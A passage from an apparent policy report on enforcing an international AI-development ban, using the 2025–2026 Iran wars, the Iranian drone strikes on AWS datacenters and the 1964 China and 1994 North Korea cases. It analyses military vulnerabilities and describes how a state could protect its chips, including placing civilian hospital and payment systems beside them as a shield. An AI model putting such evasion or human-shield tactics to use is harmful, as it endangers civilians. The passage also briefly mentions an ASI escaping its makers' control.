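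The second war ended most of the inspectors' remaining access. Since then they have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant. Iran says they can return to the damaged sites once the war is over for good and Iran's conditions are met. In September the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. The referral has had no visible effect on access.

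Satellite images from early 2026 showed vehicles coming and going at the Isfahan tunnels but did not establish what Iran was doing there. It might have been removing uranium, burying it deeper or clearing rubble. *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) cites American intelligence sources who said that by June Iran was collapsing tunnels and mining the entrances around its stock. That would make the uranium harder for commandos to seize and for Iran to use.

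### From nuclear sites to the government

American and Iranian negotiators held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi present, and planned technical discussions in Vienna for the following week. The Omani foreign minister, who was mediating, said there had been significant progress and that Iran was willing to make concessions, but Trump said he was "not thrilled".

On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran. Dawn's *From battlefields to data centres* puts the first wave at 900 strikes in 12 hours. According to the House of Commons Library's *Israel/US-Iran conflict 2026* (2026), the two governments said they aimed to change the regime and hit the nuclear and missile programmes. The attacks killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, and his son succeeded him. Trump later said that regime change had taken place, but that he distrusted the new leader.

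Nuclear sites made up a small part of the bombing. The IAEA reports damage to the entrance buildings at Natanz and severe damage to a heavy water plant, and the Institute for Science and International Security (2026) also lists a plant that processes uranium ore. Trump claims to have destroyed more than 13,000 military targets, according to Sada El-Balad's *غارات أمريكية ضد مواقع منصات صواريخ تابعة للدفاع الجوي الإيراني*. Yet Al-Monitor (2026) noted that the IAEA's first report after three months of war showed very little change in what the agency knew about the programme.

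The RAND critics of MAIM doubted that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Against Iran, whose air defences were much weaker, the United States hit hundreds of targets in half a day. It had plenty of bombs but could not use them against uranium it couldn't locate or reach.

The main fighting lasted about 40 days. Pakistan mediated a conditional ceasefire on 8 April, and five days later the US Navy began to blockade Iran's ports. In June the US and Iran signed a memorandum under which Iran would at least dilute its enriched uranium and the US would waive some sanctions, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). US Vice President JD Vance announced that Iran had agreed to readmit inspectors. But Iran's spokesman said that nuclear talks had not begun, according to The Citizen's *Vance says 'very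 good foundation' laid for Iran deal*.

The truce broke down within weeks. On 14 July Trump restored the blockade he had lifted under the memorandum and threatened to bomb power plants and bridges unless Iran returned to negotiations (The Straits Times, *Trump resumes Iran port blockade and threatens strikes on energy targets*, 2026). By 24 July American aircraft had struck Iran 13 nights in a row (Hilotin and Vasundharadevi, *US-Iran war*, 2026). At the six-month mark, the House of Commons Library's *Iran in 2026* (2026) found no talks under way, though Salem described discreet contacts in November (*US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge*, 2026).

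On 4 December Iran's top security official said the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route for Gulf oil, would stay closed until the other side met seven conditions in full. Trump said that he no longer needed a deal because the blockade was enough, and that new Israeli strikes would "make sense" once Israel had formed a government. CBS News' *Live Updates* reports both statements.

### Why Iran's retaliation spread

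In June 2025 Iran fired mostly at Israel, launching about 550 ballistic missiles at it in 12 days, by Israel's count. After the American raid, Iran fired at one US base, in Qatar, and gave enough warning that nobody died. That let both sides stop fighting the next day.

In 2026 Iran attacked Israel, American bases, and military and civilian sites in Arab states, including Amazon datacenters in the Gulf. By 17 March it had fired over 900 missiles and over 3,000 drones across 13 countries, the British foreign secretary, Yvette Cooper, told Parliament (Hansard, 2026). That is about 53 missiles a day, against 46 a day in 2025. The two counts may not be directly comparable, but they suggest that the rate of missile fire rose much less than the range of targets. Air defences stopped most of the missiles and drones, but on 1 March one drone went undetected and killed six American soldiers in Kuwait,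 according to Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026).

Part of the explanation is that in 2026 the United States fought from the first hour. In 2025 Iran could hope that leaving American bases alone would keep American forces out of the war, and later that it would limit their role. It no longer had that reason to hold back in 2026, and many of the bases were in Arab states.

The attackers' aims probably mattered more. A government that expects to lose some centrifuges can save its missiles for later, but one whose leader has just died in an air raid, and whose enemies say they want to replace it, may not survive to use them. Iran couldn't defeat the American air force, but it could make the war expensive for everyone by closing the strait, which had carried about a fifth of the world's traded oil and gas. In December oil still cost well over 30% more than before the war.

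Britain chose not to join the first strikes, its prime minister told Parliament (Hansard, 2026), but attacks still hit British bases in Bahrain, Qatar and Cyprus. Members of a coalition enforcing an AI ban could still be attacked if they left the bombing to another state, particularly if they hosted that state's aircraft.

### Why the threats failed

Before June 2025 Iran's leaders may not have believed the threats. They had heard them for two decades, and in 2019 Trump had called off an air strike on Iran at the last minute. The talks planned for 15 June gave them another reason to expect no attack before then. But disbelief can't explain why Iran still hadn't handed over the uranium by February 2026, when it knew that Israel and the United States would bomb it.

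Perhaps Iran's leaders thought that giving up the programme would be worse than being bombed. They had spent heavily on enrichment and defended it for years as a national right. They also knew that Muammar Gaddafi, the Libyan ruler, had given up his nuclear programme in 2003 and that rebels with NATO air support had killed him in 2011. This explanation is hard to test, because nobody knows how much they valued the programme. The 2015 deal shows that they would accept strict limits for a good enough offer.

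The threats also gave Iran less reason to obey, because it could expect an attack even if it did. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack would do a government 100 units of harm, giving up its programme would do it 40, and the chance of attack is 80% if it refuses. If obeying lowers that chance to 10%, the expected harm from an attack falls by 70 units, which is more than the 40 from giving up the programme, so the government gives in. If obeying lowers the chance only to 60%, the expected harm falls by just 20 units, and the government keeps its programme even though it believes the threat as much as before.

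Iran had good reason to put the second figure high. It had kept to the 2015 deal and lost the benefits anyway. Israel attacked in 2025 two days before scheduled talks, and the United States and Israel attacked in 2026 two days after a round of talks. The demands also grew from limits on enrichment to a complete end to it, and then to a change of government, which no government can accept and stay in power. After the April ceasefire, Chatham House asked in *US–Iran ceasefire* (2026) whether Washington could give credible assurances against renewed strikes. Trump later said he did not need a deal, which left Iran with even less to gain by complying.

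This third explanation seems the strongest for the period after 2018, but it fits the earlier period less well, because Iran had already defied the Security Council for years. Iran stopped its organised weapons work in 2003, according to the IAEA and Western governments, and as far as anyone knows it never enriched uranium to 90%. It may have stayed just short of a bomb because it expected an attack if it went further. If so, the threats deterred the last step but did not reverse the earlier ones. The attack ended the talks of February 2026, so nobody can say what they would have produced.

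An AI coalition would have trouble repeating even that partial success. Iran could hold its uranium enrichment at 60% for years, and inspectors could measure whether it went higher, but a large datacenter can pass a training limit within hours without any change visible to outsiders.

### How far the lesson carries over

Iran belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had accepted the rules it was accused of breaking, and its declarations gave the attackers a list of sites. A state that never joined an AI ban would not provide such a list, but it would also have no inspectors to expel, so the coalition would lose less information by raiding it than the attackers lost by raiding Iran. Iran's case closely matches that of a state that joined the ban and then left. Both wars followed critical IAEA findings, and Iran now accuses its enemies of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover.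 If members of a ban came to think declaring a datacenter made it a target, some would stop declaring them.

Israel and the United States also acted without a treaty coalition. Russia and China oppose the attacks, and in November they joined Iran in tying inspections to guarantees that nobody would bomb Iran again. A coalition that included China could isolate a non-signatory far more thoroughly and make it a more attractive offer. In this respect, the Iranian case probably understates how well a ban on AI development could be enforced.

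But a larger coalition has more members who might break its promises. In June an Israeli minister said that Israel was not bound by the American deal with Iran, according to CFR. An American assurance means little to Iran if Israel can still bomb it. Article XII of the MIRI agreement has the same weakness, since it lets any member attack on its own judgement. To reassure a non-signatory, the coalition would have to stop its most frightened member from acting alone, which would slow any attack and perhaps make the threat less believable.

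The attackers' aims in the 2026 war went far beyond the nuclear programme, so Iran's retaliation that year is a poor guide to how a state would respond to a raid on one datacenter. The limited American raid of June 2025 is a closer comparison, and Iran's response to it was mild. But that raid led to the larger war within eight months. The bombing left the uranium in place and drove out the inspectors who could have accounted for it, so the attackers had to accept the uncertainty or bomb again without knowing where to aim. Once they believed that Iran would always rebuild, replacing its government could look like the only lasting solution.

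This growth was not inevitable, since Israel's raids on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 stayed limited. In 2026 the attackers had other reasons to go further. Iran had just been through mass protests, its allies were weak, and the attackers also wanted to destroy its missiles. They would have wanted a friendlier government in Tehran even if Iran had never had a nuclear programme.

Article XII's ban on regime change, and its rule that attackers must say what would make them stop, might restrain a coalition that can check whether the target has complied, but the attackers in Iran couldn't check. When a UK parliamentary committee asked what the war was for, Lord McDonald, a former head of Britain's diplomatic service, said the clearest objective he could see was that Iran should not be a threat in future. An attacker can always argue that such an aim has not yet been met. A coalition that bombed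 a datacenter and then wanted to be sure that no copy of the model survived would have an equally open-ended aim.

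## The March 2026 strikes on Amazon's datacenters in the Gulf

Iran's retaliation in 2026 damaged three datacenters belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Two were in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and one was in Bahrain. According to DefenseScoop, several analysts think this was the first publicly confirmed case of combat damaging a large American cloud datacenter. The strikes are the closest known precedent for the raids that the MIRI agreement would permit, though the attacker was a state under heavy bombardment and the owner was one of the richest companies in the world.

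### Two days of strikes

AWS divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones". The zones have separate buildings, power and cooling, but all the zones in a region lie within 100 km of each other, as Chan explains in *Iran's revenge* (2026).

The first strike came at about 4:30 p.m. UAE time on Sunday 1 March. AWS wrote in its status notices, copied in IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), that "objects" had hit a datacenter in one of its three UAE zones and started a fire. The fire department shut off the power to the building, including the backup generators.

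Press reports usually date all three strikes to that Sunday. But AWS first reported trouble in a second UAE zone on Monday morning, within minutes of its first notice about Bahrain, which appears in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026). AWS first mentioned drones that night, when it said that they had directly struck two sites in the UAE and that a strike close to its Bahrain site had caused damage there.

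Amazon has confirmed the damage but has not discussed Iran's motives. The Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon for supporting the American military, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026). *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Iran's Fars News Agency said the Bahrain strike was meant to identify what such datacenters did for the enemy's armed forces and intelligence services.

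American forces use AWS, including to run Claude for some intelligence work, but nobody has shown that they used these sites. An Air Force contractor quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* said that classified government work stays in US-only facilities, though the strikes may have affected some contractors' data. The Guards may have mistakenly believed they were hitting a military target. A coalition could make the same mistake, because a datacenter running a bank's accounts looks much like any other from the air.

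### From "several hours" to more than six months

AWS kept lengthening its estimate of the repair time. The first three rows of the table are from AWS's status notices. The April estimate is from *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a log kept by MongoDB, a database company that rents AWS's servers. The last row is from Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

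| Date in 2026 | What AWS told customers |
|---|---|
| 1 March | Several hours to restore power and connections |
| 2 March | At least a day |
| 3 March | A "prolonged" recovery |
| 30 April | Several months |
| 15 September | Some data lost for good, and no date for restoring service |

The strikes damaged the buildings and their power supply, and the water used to fight the fires caused further damage. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* summarises an internal AWS document obtained by Business Insider. According to the document, one UAE building took a direct hit that put 14 racks of servers out of action and affected five more, and its cooling also failed. A second building suffered an indirect hit and a smaller fire, which doesn't quite match Amazon's public statement that drones struck two UAE sites directly.

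AWS's main storage service kept working normally after the first zone failed, because AWS had designed it to survive the loss of any one zone. When the second zone failed, customers had great trouble storing or retrieving data. Emirates NBD, First Abu Dhabi Bank, Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, two payments firms and the ride-hailing company Careem reported disruption.

This kind of backup works well against accidents, which rarely happen in two places at once. If each of three zones has a 1% chance of a long failure each year, and the failures are independent, the chance of losing at least two is about 0.03%. But if an enemy attacks all three and has a 50% chance of disabling each, the chance of losing at least two is 50%.

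Amazon's Bahrain region fared worse. Drones disrupted it again on 24 March, and on 1 April a fire broke out at a site linked to AWS. MongoDB reported the same day that its customers' databases in Bahrain were not operational and that nobody could move them elsewhere. In July the Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's central site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Altawell (2026), in *Iran's IRGC claims missile strike on Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, notes that nobody could verify this independently. If the claim was true, the missiles hit a region that had already been offline for more than three months.

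By September AWS had given up on recovering data that customers held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. It was still working on the other two UAE zones, including one that had been running normally in early March. About 130 services in the UAE and 140 in Bahrain remained disrupted, and AWS had restored five in each, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*. In late October EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported no reopening. AWS was replacing equipment in the UAE and had promised an update on Bahrain in early 2027.

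AWS's wording covers only data and rented resources, although Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) makes it sound as if the buildings are permanently lost. AWS has not said how many servers are beyond repair. It also does not appear to have published a cost, though it has given affected customers some relief on their bills.

### What the same damage would do to a training programme

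These were general cloud sites, and nobody has reported a large AI model being trained in them. Training clusters should have the same weakness in their power and cooling, though. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted by Kahn, says that knocking out some of the chillers can take a datacenter fully offline. Chillers and generators stand outside or on the roof, where a small warhead can wreck them. AI datacenters also tend to be much larger than the sites Iran struck, which makes them easier to find and hit.

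A cheap drone can therefore stop a large datacenter without destroying most of its chips. If the 14 racks that AWS lost had been full of AI servers, at about 33 chips per rack, they would have held roughly 470 chips. A site with 10,000 chips would still have 95% of them after losing that many. Once it had power and cooling again, it would need 3.0 days instead of 2.9 to exceed the MIRI agreement's limit.

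The count of 14 racks may be too low, because it comes from a leaked document about only one building. AWS's later failure to recover an entire zone's data also suggests worse damage. Smoke, water and heat can ruin servers that the explosion missed. But an attacker that wants to destroy the chips would have to hit the server halls, probably with much heavier weapons, and then check the damage.

The long outage also makes the strikes look more effective than similar ones might be against a government determined to build ASI. Amazon was repairing its sites during a war, put its staff's safety first, and couldn't get the heavy parts it needed through the closed Strait of Hormuz. It also had less reason to rush because most of its customers had already left. A government in a hurry could send in soldiers with rented generators, or move the surviving servers by lorry and plug them in somewhere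 else.

Repeated strikes could keep a site down, as they did in Bahrain, but only for as long as the coalition kept bombing. If engineers need 30 days to restore a site and the coalition hits it every 60 days, the site works half the time. A training run of 10^24 FLOP on 10,000 chips would easily finish within one of the 30-day working periods. A run a hundred times larger would take about 19 months instead of nine and a half, so repeated outages are more useful against very large projects than against small violations.

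Most of AWS's customers got their services running again in other regions. Careem moved overnight and announced a full recovery the next day. These moves were possible because AWS had 39 regions and plenty of spare computers. A non-signatory with one large cluster couldn't move a training run this way unless it had or could rent another cluster, and coalition members would presumably refuse to rent it one. But it could move a finished model, which takes far fewer chips to run than to train.

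The customers who lost data in Bahrain had no usable copy anywhere else. An AI project that kept all its backups on site could lose months of training in the same way, but any competent engineer would store a copy elsewhere.

### How a government could prepare

The UAE is now planning for more attacks, and a non-signatory could copy its approach. It had intended to build a 5-gigawatt AI campus on a single 26-square-kilometre site in Abu Dhabi. In September, Reuters reported that the project would probably become a network of datacenters around the country (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*). The plan is not final, and G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned.

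Spreading the chips across more sites requires more high-speed links and makes them harder to use as one supercomputer, according to KultureGeek's *Les Émirats vont disperser et fortifier leur mégaprojet de data centers IA*. That would slow the largest training runs, but would hardly hinder a state from breaking a limit as low as the MIRI agreement's. If the UAE split its 5 gigawatts into fifty sites, each could power about 71,000 H100s and exceed the limit by itself in under ten hours. A coalition with a 90% chance of destroying each site would leave five standing on average.

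Emirati officials are also considering putting facilities with the most sensitive data underground or inside mountains, according to NDTV Profit's *UAE Rethinks Blueprint For US-Backed AI Hub Amid Iran Attack Fears*. A deep enough tunnel would protect the chips from nearly any conventional bomb, as Fordow's depth protected it from Israel's. But a buried site with 100,000 chips would still have to get rid of 140 megawatts of heat through equipment that reaches the surface. The coalition could keep shutting the site down by striking that equipment, without destroying the site itself. A site with 1,000 chips would be much harder to shut down this way.

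Air defences range from fairly cheap nets and jammers to expensive missile interceptors. They would help against the kind of drones that hit AWS, but nets won't stop a cruise missile or a bomb dropped from a stealth aircraft. Iran has fired more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the UAE, which lost two datacenters in the first two days even though it spends far more on defence than most potential non-signatories.

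Stocking spare parts may be the most cost-effective way to prepare for a strike. EnterpriseAM mentions keeping them on hand so that a damaged site can recover quickly. A state that hasn't signed the ban could stockpile chillers, transformers and generators before it started training. Factories, hospitals and office blocks use the same equipment, so it would be hard to embargo.

The cheapest way to protect AI chips from attack is to put them beside services that people depend on. The strikes interrupted banking and payments for AWS's customers in the Gulf, though those customers had not meant to shield anyone. A non-signatory could deliberately put hospital records and the national payment system in the same building as its AI chips. An attack would then cut off these services to people who had nothing to do with ASI, and might kill some of them. That would make the coalition's leaders more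 reluctant to order an attack, even if it were legal.

The coalition could reduce this harm by warning civilian users to move their data before a strike, since most of AWS's customers managed to move theirs. But the warning would also give the government time to copy its model and truck away its chips, and the government could forbid its hospitals and banks to move their data. The UAE generally has strict rules about keeping domestic companies' data in the country, but it has let some of them move data abroad while AWS repairs its sites. A hostile government with the same rules could refuse to relax them without admitting that it was using patients as a shield.

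### Threats that have not stopped construction

Iran has also threatened other datacenters. In late March the Guards named 18 companies as potential targets, including American technology giants and G42. In April Iran's armed forces released a video showing a map of Stargate UAE, the first gigawatt of the Emirati campus, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." In October the speaker of Iran's parliament announced a "Persian Gulf Data Authority" to punish anyone who gave money, land or energy to AI companies that aided attacks on Iran.

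These threats were more credible than most, because Iran had already hit the same kind of target in the same country. Yet EnterpriseAM found that work on more than $100 billion of Gulf projects had continued with no broad stoppages. In September, Microsoft announced plans to invest over $10 billion in Gulf technology by 2030. Khazna, G42's datacenter division, still expected to deliver Stargate UAE's first 200 megawatts by the end of 2026.

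Some investors have hesitated. A consultant told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several international developers had become more cautious, and insurance costs have risen sharply. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI still had not signed a lease at the Emirati campus, though OpenAI told Reuters it was making good progress. Doug Madory, an internet analyst quoted in Hindustan Times, compared the datacenters to ships in the Strait of Hormuz: "if you hit two, you scare the others off". So far, though, companies seem to have responded more by asking for better protection than by leaving.

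This is discouraging for a coalition that hopes to deter construction by threatening air raids. The comparison isn't exact, since the UAE has a powerful ally and can expect the war to end, whereas a non-signatory might face opposition from most of the world for decades. But the UAE wants its campus mainly for money and influence, and a government that thought ASI would secure its survival would have a stronger reason to keep building.

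### The coalition's own datacenters

American and Chinese companies own most of the world's large datacenters, so a coalition that included both countries would have far more to lose from a war on datacenters than a small state with one or two. Winter-Levy describes datacenters as soft targets that anyone can find on Google Maps. The MIRI agreement requires members to gather their chips in a few declared places, which would make their sites slightly easier to target.

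Each gigawatt of AI datacenter costs at least $50 billion, according to an estimate in Hindustan Times. If the owner spreads that cost evenly over five years, six months offline wastes $5 billion, even if every chip survives. A few drones could cause this loss by damaging the chillers, so a state with a tiny defence budget could retaliate quite effectively if its drones could get close enough.

Many states would struggle to get close enough to attack. The Gulf sites lie within 200 miles of Iran, but a small country far from the United States could not fly cheap drones to Virginia. It could recruit people to launch small drones from nearby or attack American companies' overseas sites. The United States is adding to those overseas sites. In July it cleared eight American companies to install advanced chips in the UAE without export licences, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and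 a war* (2026). Stargate UAE stands near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has already been attacked.

Coalition governments have taken few visible steps to protect such places. AWS and other cloud companies rely on guards, fences and cameras, which are meant to keep out intruders. G42 and the Saudi company Humain have announced plans to harden their datacenters but have given no details. Winter-Levy warns that protection is expensive and makes Gulf datacenters less profitable, so their owners will probably want governments to pay for it.

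Even a well-protected datacenter could lose its connections. Iran has drawn up plans to hit undersea cables in the Gulf if the United States and Israel resume their strikes, according to a Reuters report cited in EnterpriseAM's *Masdar buys one of Greece's largest solar projects*. Cutting the cables would interrupt service for customers in many countries, including some outside the coalition, but would do much less to an isolated training cluster, which can keep running without an outside connection.

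## China in 1964 and North Korea in 1994: strikes considered and not ordered

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when foreign aircraft bombed their nuclear sites. The United States also planned such attacks on China in the early 1960s and on North Korea in 1994, but did not carry them out. Neither country had yet tested a nuclear bomb, but both could do a great deal of damage with conventional weapons.

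### Kennedy looks for a way to stop China

Mao Zedong started China's nuclear weapons programme in 1955. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to show how far President John F. Kennedy's administration went to find a way to stop it. In January 1963 McGeorge Bundy, his national security assistant, told the head of the CIA that Kennedy thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". William Foster, who ran the government's arms control agency, remembered Kennedy wondering aloud whether "an anonymous airplane" could destroy the Chinese plants.

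In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who head the American armed forces, listed ways to force China to sign a nuclear test ban. The options ranged from propaganda through sabotage, blockade and air raids to using a tactical nuclear weapon. In a covering note, General Curtis LeMay wrote that overt force was unrealistic because China might sign under pressure and then ignore the treaty, and would probably retaliate if the United States acted alone. The chiefs thought Soviet cooperation could determine whether the conflict escalated or China quickly backed down.

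China and the Soviet Union were still formally allies, though they quarrelled openly. In May Bundy offered the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, a private talk about the Chinese programme. Dobrynin instead complained about an American plan for a NATO missile force in which West Germany would have a say. Kennedy considered giving up that plan to get Soviet help, but his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, objected that America's allies were too deeply involved in it.

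In July Kennedy told his envoy Averell Harriman to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against China himself or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. He said a nuclear-armed China would become more restrained, since the countries without such weapons shouted the loudest. He also had to consider other communist governments, which would not have liked him discussing an attack on one of them.

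The Nationalist government on Taiwan was much keener. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of its leader, proposed landing commandos at the nuclear sites with American help. Kennedy asked whether aircraft carrying 300 to 500 men could reach a site as distant as Baotou without China shooting them down. He wanted to avoid another Bay of Pigs, the failed landing in Cuba in 1961, and asked for better intelligence first. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing. The plan needed so many flights that the Chiefs also proposed studying a nuclear attack, but that proposal apparently went no further.

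### The case for living with a Chinese bomb

Robert Johnson, an East Asia specialist at the State Department, was the first civilian official to work out in detail what an attack would achieve. He also asked how much a Chinese bomb would matter, and concluded in a 1963 study that it would not change the balance of power in Asia. He reasoned that China's leaders would stay cautious because American forces could devastate China, while China could not reach the United States. Even long-range missiles would not remove this asymmetry, according to a passage quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, reports that Johnson saw the bomb's direct military value to China as deterring attacks on Chinese territory.

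In April 1964 Johnson completed a second study, on ways to attack China's nuclear facilities. Burr and Richelson reconstruct its argument from later summaries because the full text was still classified when they wrote.

| Method | Johnson's objection |
|---|---|
| American air attack | It would take too many flights to destroy the targets completely |
| Air attack from Taiwan | Taiwan lacked the means, and the United States could not hide its help |
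| Agents already in China | The United States had none available |
| 100 saboteurs dropped from Taiwan | They could do great damage but not destroy a plant completely |

Johnson thought that even a successful attack would delay China's nuclear programme by only four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground with stronger air defences, and it might attack Taiwan or American bases in Asia. The main benefit would be to give India, and perhaps Japan, less reason to build bombs. George Rathjens, an arms control official, later complained that Johnson had given this benefit too little weight. He also thought the loss of two or three big cities would hurt the United States far more than it would hurt China.

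Johnson thought other countries might accept an attack on China if China was openly violating worldwide arms control treaties. But the treaties would take years to negotiate, and by then China would probably have tested a bomb and count as an existing nuclear power. Advocates of an AI ban face the same difficulty. A treaty would make enforcement look more legitimate, but it might not be agreed until after the state they most want to stop has the chips and the models.

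### September 1964

In August 1964 satellite photographs showed that a site at Lop Nur, in western China, could be ready for a nuclear test within two months. An assistant secretary of state suggested that Rusk hint in a speech at a preventive attack. Robert Johnson objected that a warning would help China prepare and give it a justification for its bomb.

On 15 September, President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided that a Chinese test was preferable to "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They left open the option of attacking if war with China broke out for other reasons, and agreed to approach the Soviet Union again about joint action. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, told Johnson's national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, that Chinese nuclear weapons had no importance against either superpower. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

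President Johnson had several reasons not to order a strike, and the documents don't show which mattered most. He was campaigning for election as the peace candidate, he feared that the conflict in Vietnam would grow into a war with China, and the Soviet Union had refused to help.

An attack might also have hit the wrong plant. The CIA assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium and thought it had found the reactor at Baotou. The bomb actually used enriched uranium from a plant at Lanzhou, which American analysts wrongly thought was behind schedule. Lanzhou had produced its first weapons-grade uranium in January 1964, so saboteurs who destroyed Baotou that summer would probably not have prevented the test. The day before the test, CIA scientists predicted that it would happen within six to eight months.

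Burr and Richelson conclude that an attack would have done far more harm than good and that the State Department's forecast of a cautious China proved much more accurate than Kennedy's fears. Supporters of an AI ban can accept this and still reject the comparison with AI. Johnson's reassurance depended on China's government controlling its weapons and fearing American ones. The same reasoning applies fairly well to a rival that uses advanced AI to gain power, but not to an ASI that escapes its makers' control, because nobody knows whether a threat could deter such a system.

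### The 1994 crisis over Yongbyon

North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In 1992 IAEA inspectors found signs that the country had separated more plutonium than it admitted. North Korea refused a special inspection and in March 1993 announced that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended the withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. In May 1994 it began unloading about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. The rods held enough plutonium for perhaps five or six bombs.

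President Bill Clinton's administration prepared sanctions at the UN, which North Korea said it would treat as an act of war. William Perry, the defence secretary, also had a plan to destroy the Yongbyon plants from the air. He later wrote that he had been confident the strike would work without spreading radioactive material, but had expected it to start a war.

Seoul lies roughly 50 km from the border, within range of some of North Korea's artillery. The journalist Don Oberdorfer reports in *The Two Koreas* that American commanders gave Clinton an estimate of 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean military casualties in the first 90 days of a war, not counting civilians. Kim Young-sam, then South Korea's president, later said he had told Clinton that he opposed a strike.

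On 16 June Clinton was discussing reinforcements with his advisers when former president Jimmy Carter telephoned from Pyongyang. North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, had told Carter he would freeze the nuclear programme while the two governments talked. In October the governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze and eventually dismantle its reactors and its plutonium plant under inspection. In return, an international consortium would build North Korea two reactors less suited to making bombs, and the United States would arrange 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year until the first new reactor was ready.

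The freeze held up North Korea's plutonium programme for about eight years, longer than Robert Johnson had expected bombing to delay China's. The small reactor could have made roughly one bomb's worth of plutonium a year, and North Korea never finished two much larger reactors. The military preparations may have helped, since they showed North Korea that the United States was serious. But North Korea agreed when it received an offer that left its government in place.

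Both sides then failed to fully keep their commitments. Oil often arrived late, and by August 2002 the builders had only just poured the first concrete for reactors due in 2003. North Korea had meanwhile been secretly buying equipment to enrich uranium. American officials confronted it in October 2002, the oil shipments stopped, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003, extracted the plutonium from the stored rods, and tested a bomb on 9 October 2006.

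The UN Security Council imposed sanctions five days later and kept tightening them until the end of 2017. By then they banned exports of coal, textiles and seafood, and capped imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year. North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests in the same period, and outside experts now estimate that it has about 50 warheads. The sanctions probably made it poorer, but they came after it had the bomb. China accounts for nearly all of North Korea's trade and didn't want the North Korean government to collapse, so it never fully enforced the sanctions. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions.

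A sanctioned state can also steal money. In February 2025 the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. That would buy 50,000 H100s at $30,000 each, if North Korea could find a seller.

### Three states that stayed outside the treaty

India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and all three built nuclear weapons without any government stopping them by force. Most experts think Israel had them by the late 1960s, though it has never confirmed this. India set off its first nuclear explosion in 1974, and both India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998.

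Fear of retaliation is only part of the explanation. The United States was also friendly with Israel, and in the 1980s it needed Pakistan's help to arm rebels fighting the Soviet army in Afghanistan. It sanctioned India and Pakistan after their 1998 tests, then lifted most of the sanctions within about three years. In 2008 the main nuclear suppliers agreed to let India buy civilian nuclear technology, although India still had not joined the treaty.

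A government thinking of staying out of an AI ban could learn from India that other states will eventually accept what it has built if it holds out long enough and makes itself useful. The coalition would have to refuse that acceptance for as long as the ban lasted, even when the non-signatory was a valued ally or a large market.

### How the power to retaliate weakens a threat

Perry thought a raid on North Korea would succeed, but the expected retaliation outweighed the benefit. North Korea could make the same calculation and conclude that Clinton was unlikely to attack. A state that can retaliate is therefore less likely to believe a threat to attack it. The same reasoning applies in the dispute over MAIM, where the more retaliation a government expects, the greater the danger it must see before it attacks.

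A state can deter an attack without nuclear weapons if it can hurt something the attacker cares about, which may belong to another country. In 1964 that was partly Taiwan, and in 1994 it was mostly Seoul. Under the MIRI agreement, any member could attack a non-signatory on its own judgement, so a distant member could order a raid and leave the target's neighbours to suffer the retaliation. Those neighbours would have good reason to demand a veto, which would make the threat even less credible.

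Nuclear weapons make the problem worse, and better AI probably won't change that. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even AGI would not let a state reliably destroy a well-prepared rival's nuclear forces. The attacker could not test such an attack in the real world, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep their controls off the network. A coalition observing its own ban would have even less chance of success, because it would have stopped building more powerful AI.

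### Preventive attack depends on what leaders believe

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) ask whether AGI could tempt governments into war. They identify the variables that create pressure for a preventive attack and apply them to three scenarios. In the theory they draw on, a government is more tempted to attack when it expects a large and lasting loss of power, doesn't trust its rival to keep a deal once power has shifted, and thinks an attack would succeed without consequences it couldn't bear.

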